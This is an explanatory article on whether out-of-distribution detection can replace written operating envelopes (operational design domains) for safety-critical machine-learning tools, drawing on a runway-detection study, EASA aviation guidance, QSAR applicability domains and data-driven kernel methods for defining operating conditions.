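# Out-of-distribution detection as an alternative to stated operating envelopes

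## Operating envelopes, training data and the detection task

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs to a machine-learning model that do not come from the distribution that produced its training data. Engineers use it during operation. When an image, sensor reading or patient record arrives, a second procedure checks whether it is familiar enough for people to rely on the model's answer. The older way to protect a narrow tool from unsuitable inputs is to write down the conditions under which people may use it, such as weather, altitude or patient age. These written conditions are the tool's operating envelope, which driving and aviation standards call the operational design domain (ODD). Whether a boundary learned from data can replace a written one depends on how both relate to the set of inputs the model handles correctly.

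### Three regions of one input space

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) worked with a detector whose only task is to find the runway in a camera image as an aircraft comes in to land. The detector receives one image and returns a rectangle around the runway, from which other software can compute the aircraft's position. Its input space is the set of all images that could reach it, including useless ones.

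The operating envelope is the part of that space that covers landings on runways with distinctive markings, in clear daylight without fog or rain, with the whole runway in view. The aircraft must also be within an approach cone that extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out and at most 4 degrees to either side, on a path that descends at between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw. A simple rule can check the cone using only position and motion sensors, without the image.

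The training data mark out a second region, the training support. It contains the in-distribution images, which are those that the process behind the training set could have produced. This region can't be observed directly, so its boundary has to be estimated from a finite sample, such as the 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways that Dario and colleagues used for training.

The model scope is the set of inputs on which a given model is correct. For the runway detector, "correct" means that the predicted and true rectangles share at least 70% of the area they cover together, and that the detector misses no runway and reports none that isn't there. Retraining the network changes its scope even if the envelope and the data stay the same. The scope is theoretical, since determining it in full would require the right answer for every possible image.

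Engineers try to make the three regions match. Safety authorities recommend that developers specify the envelope first and then collect training data that represents it. The two still differ. When Dario and colleagues checked the original training set of 12,212 images against the approach cone, only about 64% fell inside, and they removed the rest. The envelope also covers runways missing from the data, since it admits any suitably marked runway and the training set shows 22. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a traffic-sign detector trained on only a few images of a rare sign. The sign is inside the envelope, but the model may never learn it.

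A network can generalise to inputs unlike anything in its training set, but it can also fail on inputs that closely resemble its training examples. Hodge and colleagues trace some of these failures to the training process. Developers who tune a network for the highest overall score may end up with one that has not learned a particular sign, even though the data contained it. Adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to cause an error, can also cause failures close to the training data.

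A list of conditions also doesn't guarantee that the network will be right when they are met or wrong when they aren't. The network might find a runway correctly in light rain, even if the envelope excludes rain. Dario and colleagues leave such successes out of their scheme on the grounds that the tool should never receive those images. Now suppose the weather is clear, the aircraft is inside the cone and the runway has unusually pale concrete. The image is within the written envelope, but an OOD detector may flag it, and the network may still place the rectangle correctly. Whether the flag was a mistake depends on which region the monitor is meant to guard. Some researchers argue that it should guard the model scope.

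### Features, scores and thresholds

A detector has to compare a new input with the training data, and raw pixels work poorly for this. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) points out that two images with similar pixels can show very different things. Most detectors therefore work in a feature space, a space of numbers that describe the input. These numbers can be descriptors, which people choose, or learned features, which a neural network computes in its inner layers on the way to an answer. Dario and colleagues use brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges as descriptors. The choice of features limits what a detector can detect. For example, a lorry on the runway would barely change any of those four descriptors.

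The detector uses the features to compute a detector score, one number per input, with higher values for inputs less like the training data. It flags every input whose score exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can increase both rates but cannot decrease either, so somebody has to decide how many more false alarms to accept in order to detect more OOD inputs.

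The main families of methods differ in where the score or the threshold comes from:

- Density methods estimate how much probability the training distribution puts in the neighbourhood of the input.
- Distance methods measure how far the input lies from the training examples, or from a summary of them, in feature space.
- Ensemble methods train several models for the same task and measure how much their answers disagree.
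- Conformal methods add a threshold to an existing score, computed from separate calibration inputs so that the false-alarm rate stays under a chosen bound, provided that reordering the calibration and test inputs would not change their joint distribution (an assumption called exchangeability).

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An input can be unfamiliar to a model because of covariate shift or semantic shift. Under covariate shift, inputs look different but the labels still apply, so the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes while the distribution of labels given an input, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. Hogde and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to no class in the training data, as when a sign detector for the European market is shown a Chinese traffic sign.

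Research communities do not agree on whether covariate shift counts as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detection with ensembles of image classifiers, treats covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution because a good classifier should still get them right. That is the usual view. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes semantic shift as the mainstream target, but notes that some researchers also want to reject covariate-shifted inputs because accuracy tends to drop on them. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) includes a stricter "full-spectrum" test in which a detector must flag new classes and let altered images of known classes through. Dario and colleagues, by contrast, treat both kinds of shift as threats that an OOD monitor should catch.

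The disagreement matters if a detector is to replace an operating envelope. Fog over a runway is covariate shift, and the written conditions exclude it. A detector that gets excellent results on a semantic benchmark may do so partly because it ignores such changes.

Benchmarks also grade OOD inputs by difficulty. Near-OOD inputs belong to different classes from the training data but look similar to it, while far-OOD inputs also look different. For a model that recognises certain skin lesions, a near-OOD input would be a skin condition missing from the training set, photographed with the same camera in the same clinic. A street scene would be far OOD. Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect, and they are probably the greater concern in a clinic, where people will rarely submit images unrelated to skin.

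### How researchers grade a detector

The most common measure, AUROC, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), whose choice of measures later work on OOD detection followed, describes this area as the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

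A deployed detector, however, runs at one threshold, and its users must deal with the false alarms that occur there, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) stresses. Researchers therefore often also report FPR@95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate), the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. A lower value is better. The name has caused some confusion because papers differ on which class is positive. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) uses the definition above, while *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) uses the reverse, the share of in-distribution inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*,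 found both conventions in the literature and warned that they are different metrics under one name.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also criticize how many benchmarks set the threshold. These benchmarks allow a different threshold for each OOD dataset, which assumes that the operator knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will appear. In real use, the operator has to use a single threshold without knowing this. They recommend setting it on in-distribution data, or on a separate OOD set not used in the final test.

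### Why rare inputs make false alarms dominate

Suppose a tool receives 10,000 inputs, of which 10 are OOD. The detector catches 9 of the 10 and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the other 9,990 inputs produce about 500 false alarms. Less than 2% of all alarms (9 of about 509) are for inputs that are really OOD.

In general, if a fraction *π* of inputs is OOD, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

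*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

The table keeps the detector fixed and changes only how common OOD inputs are.

| OOD inputs among 10,000 | Caught (90%) | False alarms (5%) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

The AUROC is the same in every row. The detection rate is a share of the OOD inputs alone and the false-alarm rate a share of the in-distribution inputs alone, so the proportion of OOD to in-distribution inputs doesn't affect the curve. If this detector's ROC curve is drawn as straight lines through its one known point, 90% detection at 5% false alarms, the area is 0.925. Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough grading, which they call debatable, counts anything above 0.9 as excellent. FPR@95 doesn't reflect the proportion either. It fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% by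 definition, and this detector's value is 10% whether OOD inputs are common or rare.

Statisticians disagree about whether the AUROC is to blame for this. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, consider ROC plots deceptive when one class is rare, and prefer plots that show precision, the share of alarms that are real. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, answer that independence from the class balance is an advantage because it allows comparison across datasets, and that anyone who knows the balance can compute precision from a point on the curve. They are right about the arithmetic, but the person deciding whether to install a detector needs to know the balance at the place of use, which a benchmark does not supply. The experiments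 in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, for instance, use one OOD input for every five in-distribution ones, a ratio at which 78% of the example detector's alarms would be real.

A better detection rate would barely increase the share of alarms that are real, which would still be about 2% if the detector caught all 10 OOD inputs. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about software that detects computer break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them from attacks, and calculated that even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate would have to be near 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. He expected that security officers who faced mostly false alarms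 would soon learn to ignore every alarm. The benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) raises a similar concern about medical imaging, where OOD inputs are rare and false alarms can make a system unusable.

A false alarm in this sense may lose nothing, since the network might have got that in-distribution image wrong anyway. Dario and colleagues therefore measure the availability cost instead, which is the share of all inputs that the monitor rejects even though the model would have handled them correctly.

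### Four disputes

Density methods assume that inputs with high likelihood are familiar. Researchers dispute this because some generative models, as Salehi and colleagues note, assign higher likelihood to abnormal inputs absent from training than to normal ones. Researchers also disagree on whether a classifier's features reveal unfamiliar inputs, since training shapes those features to tell the known classes apart. They further disagree on how closely detector scores track the model's errors, and on whether a detector can replace a written operating envelope or can only work inside one.

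## The case for stating the envelope in words

Safety engineers start from a written envelope because somebody has to decide what a tool is for before anyone can collect data for it. The list of conditions then guides the choice of training data and tests, and users have to keep to it. An OOD detector can't replace the envelope at this first stage, because nobody can build one until the data exist.

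### What the standards ask for

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from the car industry. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines it in J3016, its standard on levels of driving automation. An ODD is the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

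The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses nearly the same phrase but splits the idea across two levels. In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the "operational domain" is the set of conditions under which a whole product or AI-based system is "specifically designed to function as intended". EASA uses "ODD" for a more detailed set of conditions that applies to one component, consisting of the machine-learning model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. A car maker's ODD therefore corresponds to EASA's operational domain, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). For a runway detector, the operational domain would cover the weather and the approaches the aircraft may fly, while the ODD would add camera image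 properties such as brightness, contrast and blur.

EASA asks developers to define the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD), trace them to the operational domain where possible, and have experts review the ranges and how they depend on each other. Developers should also write requirements for monitoring the ODD in operation and separate requirements for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, so EASA does not treat the two as alternatives. This is guidance, and EASA is cautious about how far it can support a safety case. Because experience with supervised learning is still limited, EASA will not at first accept components that include items at the two most demanding assurance levels.

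EASA has since moved towards formal rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists the operational domain among the notice's main subjects. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June, for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations where no human may be present.

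A written domain is still part of EASA's approach. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes assurance as evidence that a system performs safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". EASA leaves developers to work out how to draw up that domain. Werner and colleagues note that EASA sets objectives without specifying tools or methods, and they expected the first industry standards for certifying AI in aviation, ED-324 and ARP6983, to appear in 2026.

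### A landing envelope in six parameters

The runway detector's approach cone shows how simple such a rule can be. It limits along-track distance, lateral angle, vertical path angle, roll (within 10 degrees), pitch and yaw. A computer can calculate all six from the runway's coordinates and the aircraft's own sensors. At two nautical miles from the runway, for example, a path angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees puts the aircraft about 470 to 810 feet above the runway, and the lateral limit of 4 degrees allows about 260 metres to either side. An aircraft at 600 feet and 100 metres to the left is therefore within all three position limits, but at 900 feet it would be outside the cone regardless of the camera image.

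Engineers can verify this rule before the first flight by reading all of it and testing values just inside and just outside each limit. They can also translate a written operational design domain automatically into monitoring software, which reduces the risk that the program and the document differ. A detector score computed from learned features is harder to verify because nobody can list the images it will flag. Engineers must estimate its detection rate from samples of out-of-distribution inputs, and the estimate may not hold for other kinds of input.

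A pilot who learns that the aircraft is 90 feet too high can correct the descent or abandon the approach. An alarm from an OOD detector means only that the image is unusual, and the pilot may not know what to change. Written limits also help before departure, when a crew can compare the forecast with the permitted weather and, if necessary, plan to land without the tool.

The same limits divide responsibility. The developer has to show that the tool works inside the envelope, and the operator has to keep it there. After an accident, investigators can compare the recorded flight with the limits and see which side failed. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants, among other things, where the boundaries of the intended domain lie and what people should not use the system for. A developer who answered "whatever the detector rejects" would give the operator no limits to plan with.

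Engineers also value the envelope because it doesn't depend on the model. If they retrain the runway network, the cone stays the same, and they can compare the old and new versions under the same conditions. A detector that works on the network's learned features changes with every retraining, so they would have to validate it again each time.

This independence is only partial under EASA's scheme, which lets developers set narrower ranges for the ODD than for the operational domain so that the component operates only where the model performs as required. Developers may refine those ranges over several rounds and stop when the model reaches its performance target. The ODD therefore depends partly on what one model could do, and not only on the mission that determines the operational domain.

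The cone also covers only part of the runway detector's envelope. Position and motion sensors can't detect fog or distinctive runway markings. The operator needs weather reports, airport data or a person looking out of the window to check those conditions, and some of these sources are slower and coarser than a position sensor.

### From written conditions to data

Engineers have to translate the envelope into properties of the data, because a developer cannot tell from a limit on weather or altitude which images to collect. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) sort the parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, and for optical sensors they include brightness, contrast and blur. Operational parameters, such as altitude and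 pitch, describe the aircraft's own state. System health parameters cover whether the tool must keep working after, for instance, a sensor failure. Each parameter gets a range and, where it matters, a distribution of how often its values occur.

The geometry determines some image properties. From the cone's outer limit of 3 nautical miles, the near end of a runway 45 metres wide spans about half a degree of the camera's view. From the inner limit of 0.08 nautical miles, it spans about 17 degrees. The training images therefore need runways at apparent widths across that whole range, and engineers can measure the width in each image. Other conditions are harder to specify this way. EASA accepts that in computer vision people will have to define some parameters, such as weather or the time of year, by their meaning, and asks experts to review these definitions too.

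Kaakai and colleagues then classify data by their position relative to the ODD. Nominal data lie in its interior, edge cases have one parameter at its limit, and feasible corner cases lie where limits meet. A model has to generalise to new nominal data and also behave correctly at the edges and corners, but a random sample of ordinary flights might include few such cases.

Their main example is a function used during takeoff. The written ODD covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. The developers have too few takeoffs from below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. A takeoff at 1,300 feet below sea level is then within the component's ODD but outside the model's smaller one, so the rest of the component has to recognise it and handle it another way.

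This is a strong argument for writing the envelope first. The developers found the gap by comparing the data with a document, before any aircraft had tried such a takeoff. An OOD detector trained on the same data might also have flagged the takeoff, but only when an aircraft attempted it.

### Showing that the data cover the envelope

Besides defining the ODD, developers have to show that their test data cover all of it. EASA asks for data that are complete, meaning they include every relevant combination of conditions, and representative, meaning those combinations occur in roughly the right proportions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) proposes checking representativeness first, because adding data to correct the proportions changes which combinations are present and would invalidate an earlier completeness check.

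Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, offer a way to measure completeness. Engineers merge related parameters, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, and divide each remaining parameter into intervals. Every combination of intervals forms a cell, and a cell counts as covered once a single data point falls inside it. Coverage is

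*r* = (required cells with at least one data point) / (all required cells),

and the data are complete only if *r* = 1.

Stefani and colleagues tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five variables are the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. At the chosen resolution, these give 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 cells, or about 55 million. They then reduced the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed to one interval each, which left 192,000 cells.

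Next they used the physics of the encounter to remove more cells. In their scenarios the other aircraft flies level, and the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. With *τ* seconds left, two aircraft can come within 100 feet of each other vertically only if their present separation is at most

100 + (3,200 / 60) × *τ* feet.

With 10 seconds left, this is about 630 feet, so they could drop cells with larger separations. They also dropped encounters in which the two aircraft were moving apart vertically. Together, the two rules left 76,416 cells.

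The existing dataset's 1.97 million rows covered only 2,001 of those cells, or 2.62%. Stefani and colleagues had expected a low figure because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The result is still useful because the method lists every empty cell, and engineers can turn each one into a new simulation. It also shows that a large dataset may be far from complete.

Their claim to have kept every safety-relevant combination is less convincing. By far the largest reduction came from fixing two variables, and a dataset could reach full coverage without any encounters in which the other aircraft climbs. The rule about aircraft that are moving apart also appears to remove some dangerous cases. Suppose the other aircraft is 50 feet above and 5 seconds away, and the pilot's own aircraft is descending at 300 feet per minute. The vertical gap is growing, but it will be only 75 feet when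 they pass, well under the paper's 100-foot threshold for a near collision.

A large envelope is also hard to cover with data. Dividing each of the landing cone's six parameters into ten intervals gives a million cells, of which the runway detector's 6,410 training images could cover at most 0.64%. Adding brightness or blur as parameters would lower that share. A single data point is enough to cover a cell but doesn't show that the model behaves correctly there, so Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety.

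*MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), from a project commissioned by EASA, reached a similarly modest conclusion. The project tried out methods for assessing a dataset's completeness and representativeness, using aviation tasks such as collision avoidance and inspecting aircraft for damage. The methods helped to structure an assessment, but the report says that all of them "remain fuzzy" and need rigorous analysis by experts. It recommends using the ODD to decide in advance what data to gather, and the trained model's behaviour to see where to adjust the dataset afterwards.

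### What the list may leave out

The main objection to written envelopes is that engineers use machine learning for tasks they can't specify, so they may also fail to list every condition that affects the network's output. For example, they train a network to find runways because nobody can write down how to recognise one from pixel values. EASA acknowledges that the behaviour of data-driven systems may be difficult to describe fully through requirements.

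Suppose that rain has just stopped and the wet runway reflects a bright sky. It is day, there is no fog or rain, and the aircraft is inside the cone, so every listed condition holds. Yet glare may have made the markings almost invisible. Kaakai and colleagues call such data "novelty", meaning data that fall inside the ODD as written but would have fallen outside if it had included another parameter. A missing parameter can also lead people to exclude data that the tool should handle.

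Full coverage of the listed parameters would not guarantee coverage of the features a network has learned. Stefani and colleagues point out that a network may form nearly identical internal representations of inputs that differ in meaning, or very different representations of inputs that are close together in the operational design domain. They regard the two kinds of coverage as complementary.

Engineers can still specify the conditions of use when they can't specify the task. Nobody can write a rule for recognising a runway, but people have long specified the weather and altitudes in which an aircraft may fly without describing everything that happens inside it. Engineers also don't expect to get the list of conditions right at once. EASA's process refines the ODD during training, and engineers can add a missing parameter after they identify a novel case. They can also take candidate parameters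 from data, and *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes a kernel method for building an ODD this way.

The takeoff example includes such a correction. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so if the function is meant to serve them, its developers have to raise the limit to, say, Mach 0.5. Kaakai and colleagues describe this as a missing requirement that would be discovered in operation.

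But that error is easy to find, because speed was already on the list and any routine check would show aircraft exceeding the limit. The wet runway passes every check because the relevant parameter is missing from the list. Engineers would discover the omission only if the network failed or somebody happened to study the images, and in a landing aid the first failure may be serious. Adding the parameter, with ten intervals, would also multiply the number of cells to cover by ten. The engineers' best way to handle the wet runway is therefore the OOD detection that EASA already requires alongside the written ODD, provided that the detector responds to glare that nobody thought to list.

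## The case for drawing the envelope from training data: density and distance

The written conditions for the runway detector allowed a wet runway because nobody had listed glare. Some people prefer to draw the boundary from the training data instead. They argue that a fitted model interpolates, so its answer for a new input follows the pattern of nearby training examples. On this view, the model's domain is the region where its training data lie, whatever the written conditions are.

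A small calculation shows why a model's predictions are less trustworthy outside the range of its training data. Suppose the true relationship is *y* = *x*², the training data lie evenly between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, and the model is a straight line. The best-fitting line is *y* = *x* − 1/6, and its error never exceeds 0.17 within that range. At *x* = 3, however, the line gives 2.83 when the right answer is 9, and a user who checked the fit only between 0 and 1 would not see this error.

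The argument depends on the true relationship being fairly smooth between neighbouring examples. If *y* jumped to 5 in a narrow gap between two training points, the line would fail there too, even though a new input in the gap would lie in the middle of the data. Researchers dispute how often this happens with real networks.

### How chemists define a model's domain

Chemists have made this view part of regulation. They use quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) models, which predict a property of a compound, such as its toxicity, from numbers that describe its structure. In November 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, agreed on five items of information that should accompany such a model when a regulator considers it. The third item in the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative)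 Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) is "a defined domain of applicability". According to the explanatory note, these models simplify chemistry, so their predictions are reliable only for certain types of structure, physicochemical property and mechanism of action. The OECD (2023) kept the requirement in a checklist for assessing models.

Chemists call this region the applicability domain. *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* quotes a definition under which a model should ideally predict only within its domain, "by interpolation not extrapolation". This matters in Europe because the EU's chemicals law, REACH, accepts QSAR predictions where experimental data are lacking, provided that the user can justify the model. But *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models to Predict Thyroid Hormone* disruption found no explicit domain for 32 models, about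 37% of those it covered.

Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, describe the classical ways to draw the boundary. The simplest is a bounding box. It admits a compound if each descriptor *x*ₖ lies between the lowest and highest values in the training set:

min(*x*ₖ) ≤ *x*ₖ ≤ max(*x*ₖ), for every descriptor *k*.

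The runway detector's approach cone works the same way, except that people chose its limits. A box doesn't account for how descriptors vary together. Suppose the training set contains light compounds that dissolve in water and heavy compounds that dissolve in fat. A light compound that dissolves in fat would pass both range checks even though no training compound resembles it. Chemists can reduce this problem by rotating the axes to follow the main directions in which the data vary before drawing the box.

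A convex hull fits more tightly. It is the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points, like the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. It becomes hard to compute as descriptors are added, and it still encloses any gaps between groups of data. For example, two round clusters with a radius of 1.5 and centres about 7.1 apart have a combined area of 14.1, but the hull around them has an area of 28.3, so half of it is empty.

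Leverage measures how far a compound lies from the centre of the training data. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, which concerns a family of persistent industrial chemicals, combines it with a bounding box. If *X* is the table of training descriptors and *x* the descriptors of the new compound, the leverage is

*h* = *x*ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*x*,

and the compound is outside the domain if *h* exceeds 3(*p* + 1)/*n*, for *p* descriptors and *n* training compounds. That limit is three times the average leverage of the training compounds in a model with an intercept.

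Sahigara and colleagues used models that predict how strongly chemicals accumulate in living organisms, with five descriptors and 378 training compounds. A linear regression with these dimensions would have a leverage limit of 3 × 6/378, or about 0.048. Leverage rises with the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the centre of the data in units of the data's spread. This limit corresponds to a distance of about 4.1 standard deviations.

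Leverage can miss gaps in the training data too. If the data form two separate clusters of equal size, the centre lies halfway between them. A compound there gets the lowest possible leverage, although it may be further from any training compound than some compounds the method rejects.

Nearest-neighbour methods avoid this by measuring the distance to individual training compounds. One version averages the distances to the *k* closest ones,

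*d*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × (sum of the distances from *x* to its *k* nearest neighbours),

and rejects the compound if the average is too large. The midpoint between two clusters then gets a high score. But somebody has to choose the limit, and Sahigara and colleagues found no strict rules for it in the literature. A limit that suits a crowded part of the training data may be too strict for a sparse part. Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, therefore set a pattern of limits that varies across the training compounds.

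Density methods also detect gaps in the training data. One method places a Gaussian "potential" on every training compound, highest at the compound and lower further away. It adds up the potentials at a new compound and rejects the compound if the total falls below a cut-off taken from the training data.

Chemists judge these boundaries by comparing prediction errors on either side, as Sahigara and colleagues did for test compounds inside and outside each domain. If the model predicts the outside compounds better, they suspect that the method for defining the domain has described the data badly. *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* also measures the share of compounds that remain inside, because a domain could give accurate predictions just by admitting very few compounds.

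### A kernel on every recorded state

Johann Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center apply the density approach to operating envelopes. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, they derive an ODD from recorded operating states, each a list of parameter values such as altitude and speed. They intend the method mainly for older or complex systems whose operating conditions experts can't fully describe.

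The procedure starts by merging records that differ by less than the sensors can resolve. Otherwise a state would get more weight simply because the recorder logged it many times. In one test, duplicate records distorted the region, leaving an overlap of only 0.685 with the duplicate-free version (shared area divided by combined area). Merging the duplicates raised the overlap to 0.936.

Each remaining record becomes an anchor with its own Gaussian kernel. The kernel gives any state *x* an affinity between 0 and 1, which falls as *x* moves away from the anchor:

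αᵢ(*x*) = exp(−½ × sum over *k* of (*x*ₖ − *x*ᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ²).

Here *x*ᵢₖ is the anchor's value for parameter *k*, and σᵢₖ is the kernel's width in that direction. Christensen and colleagues then combine the affinities as

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*)).

This is also the formula for the chance that at least one of several independent events occurs. If two anchors are each one standard deviation from *x*, each affinity is exp(−½) = 0.607, and the combined affinity is 1 − 0.393² = 0.845. Adding the two would give 1.21, but the combined affinity cannot exceed 1. With both anchors two standard deviations away, the combined affinity is 0.25, and at three it is 0.02.

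A state belongs to the ODD if its combined affinity reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration on held-out records.

The kernel widths depend on the spacing of the data. The largest possible width is the median gap between an anchor and its nearest neighbour, multiplied by the square root of ln *N*, where *N* is the number of anchors. With 1,000 anchors, this is 2.63 median gaps. The width shrinks exponentially as the nearest neighbour gets further away. If the neighbour is one median gap away along a parameter, the width in that direction is about 1.6 gaps, and if it is five gaps away, the width is about 0.2. The envelope therefore extends very little around an isolated record but forms a continuous region where records are crowded.

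Sometimes engineers also have records of states that must stay outside the envelope, which Christensen and colleagues call OOD samples. The algorithm finds the OOD sample with the highest affinity and shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it. It repeats this until every OOD sample's affinity is at or below a chosen limit. They prove that the procedure always finishes.

Suppose the state in the two-anchor example is such a sample, the limit is 0.01 and each step halves one kernel's variance (its squared width). The algorithm needs eight steps, four for each kernel, which leave both kernels a quarter as wide and reduce the affinity from 0.845 to below 0.001. The kernels shrink in every direction, so states on the far side of each anchor also lose affinity. In tests on artificial regions, up to 5% of the held-out valid points that had been inside the ODD fell outside it after such adjustments.

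### Tests on known regions and on collision avoidance

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial regions with known boundaries, using 1,000 anchors for each. They compared it with standard one-class methods, which learn a region only from examples inside it. Kernel density estimation adds up kernels, a Gaussian mixture fits a few bell-shaped clusters, and a one-class support vector machine fits a smooth boundary around the data.

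The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect method. In this test, precision is the share of accepted points that lie inside the region, and recall is the share of points inside the region that the method accepts.

| Method | Cut square | Ring | Two discs | Banana | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-based ODD | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
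| Kernel density estimation | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

The Gaussian mixture scores better than the kernel-based ODD in all five columns, and plain nearest-neighbour distance scores almost the same as the kernel-based ODD. Christensen and colleagues argue that their method suits a safety case, not that it estimates density better than other methods. Their reasons are that the same data always produce the same region, regardless of the order in which they arrive, and that the region excludes known OOD samples. Nearest-neighbour distance shares the first advantage, since it doesn't depend on the order of the data either.

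The convex hull did badly on the two discs for the reason given above. The discs have the same dimensions as the two clusters in that calculation, and the hull's overlap with them was 0.488, close to the one half that the geometry predicts. The kernel-based ODD scored 0.855. On the ring, which has a small hole, the hull scored 0.898, slightly better than the kernels' 0.892. There the hull wrongly included the hole, and the kernels wrongly included a thin strip along the edges.

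The choice of threshold mattered a great deal in five dimensions. At a threshold of 0.5, the kernel-based ODD accepted 86% of the points outside the true region, because many weak affinities can combine into a strong one. Ten anchors, each two standard deviations away, have individual affinities of only 0.135, but their combined affinity is 0.77. Calibration largely fixed this. In separate tests that included the five-dimensional region, calibrated thresholds rejected at least 93% of outside points.

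Christensen and colleagues then used recorded states from VerticalCAS, the system in the coverage study by Stefani and colleagues, and from its horizontal counterpart, which advises turns. They took 622,110 anchors from the vertical system's recordings and 385,925 from the horizontal system's. Earlier work had already defined the ODDs, so they could check each new region against a million test points.

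Precision stayed above 0.99 at every threshold, so the regions were almost entirely inside the known ODDs. But even at the lowest threshold, they contained only 63% of the vertical system's valid test points and 66% of the horizontal system's. With thresholds calibrated to exclude at most 10% of familiar states, the shares fell to 59% and 46%. Christensen and colleagues explain that large parts of the known ODDs contain no recorded states.

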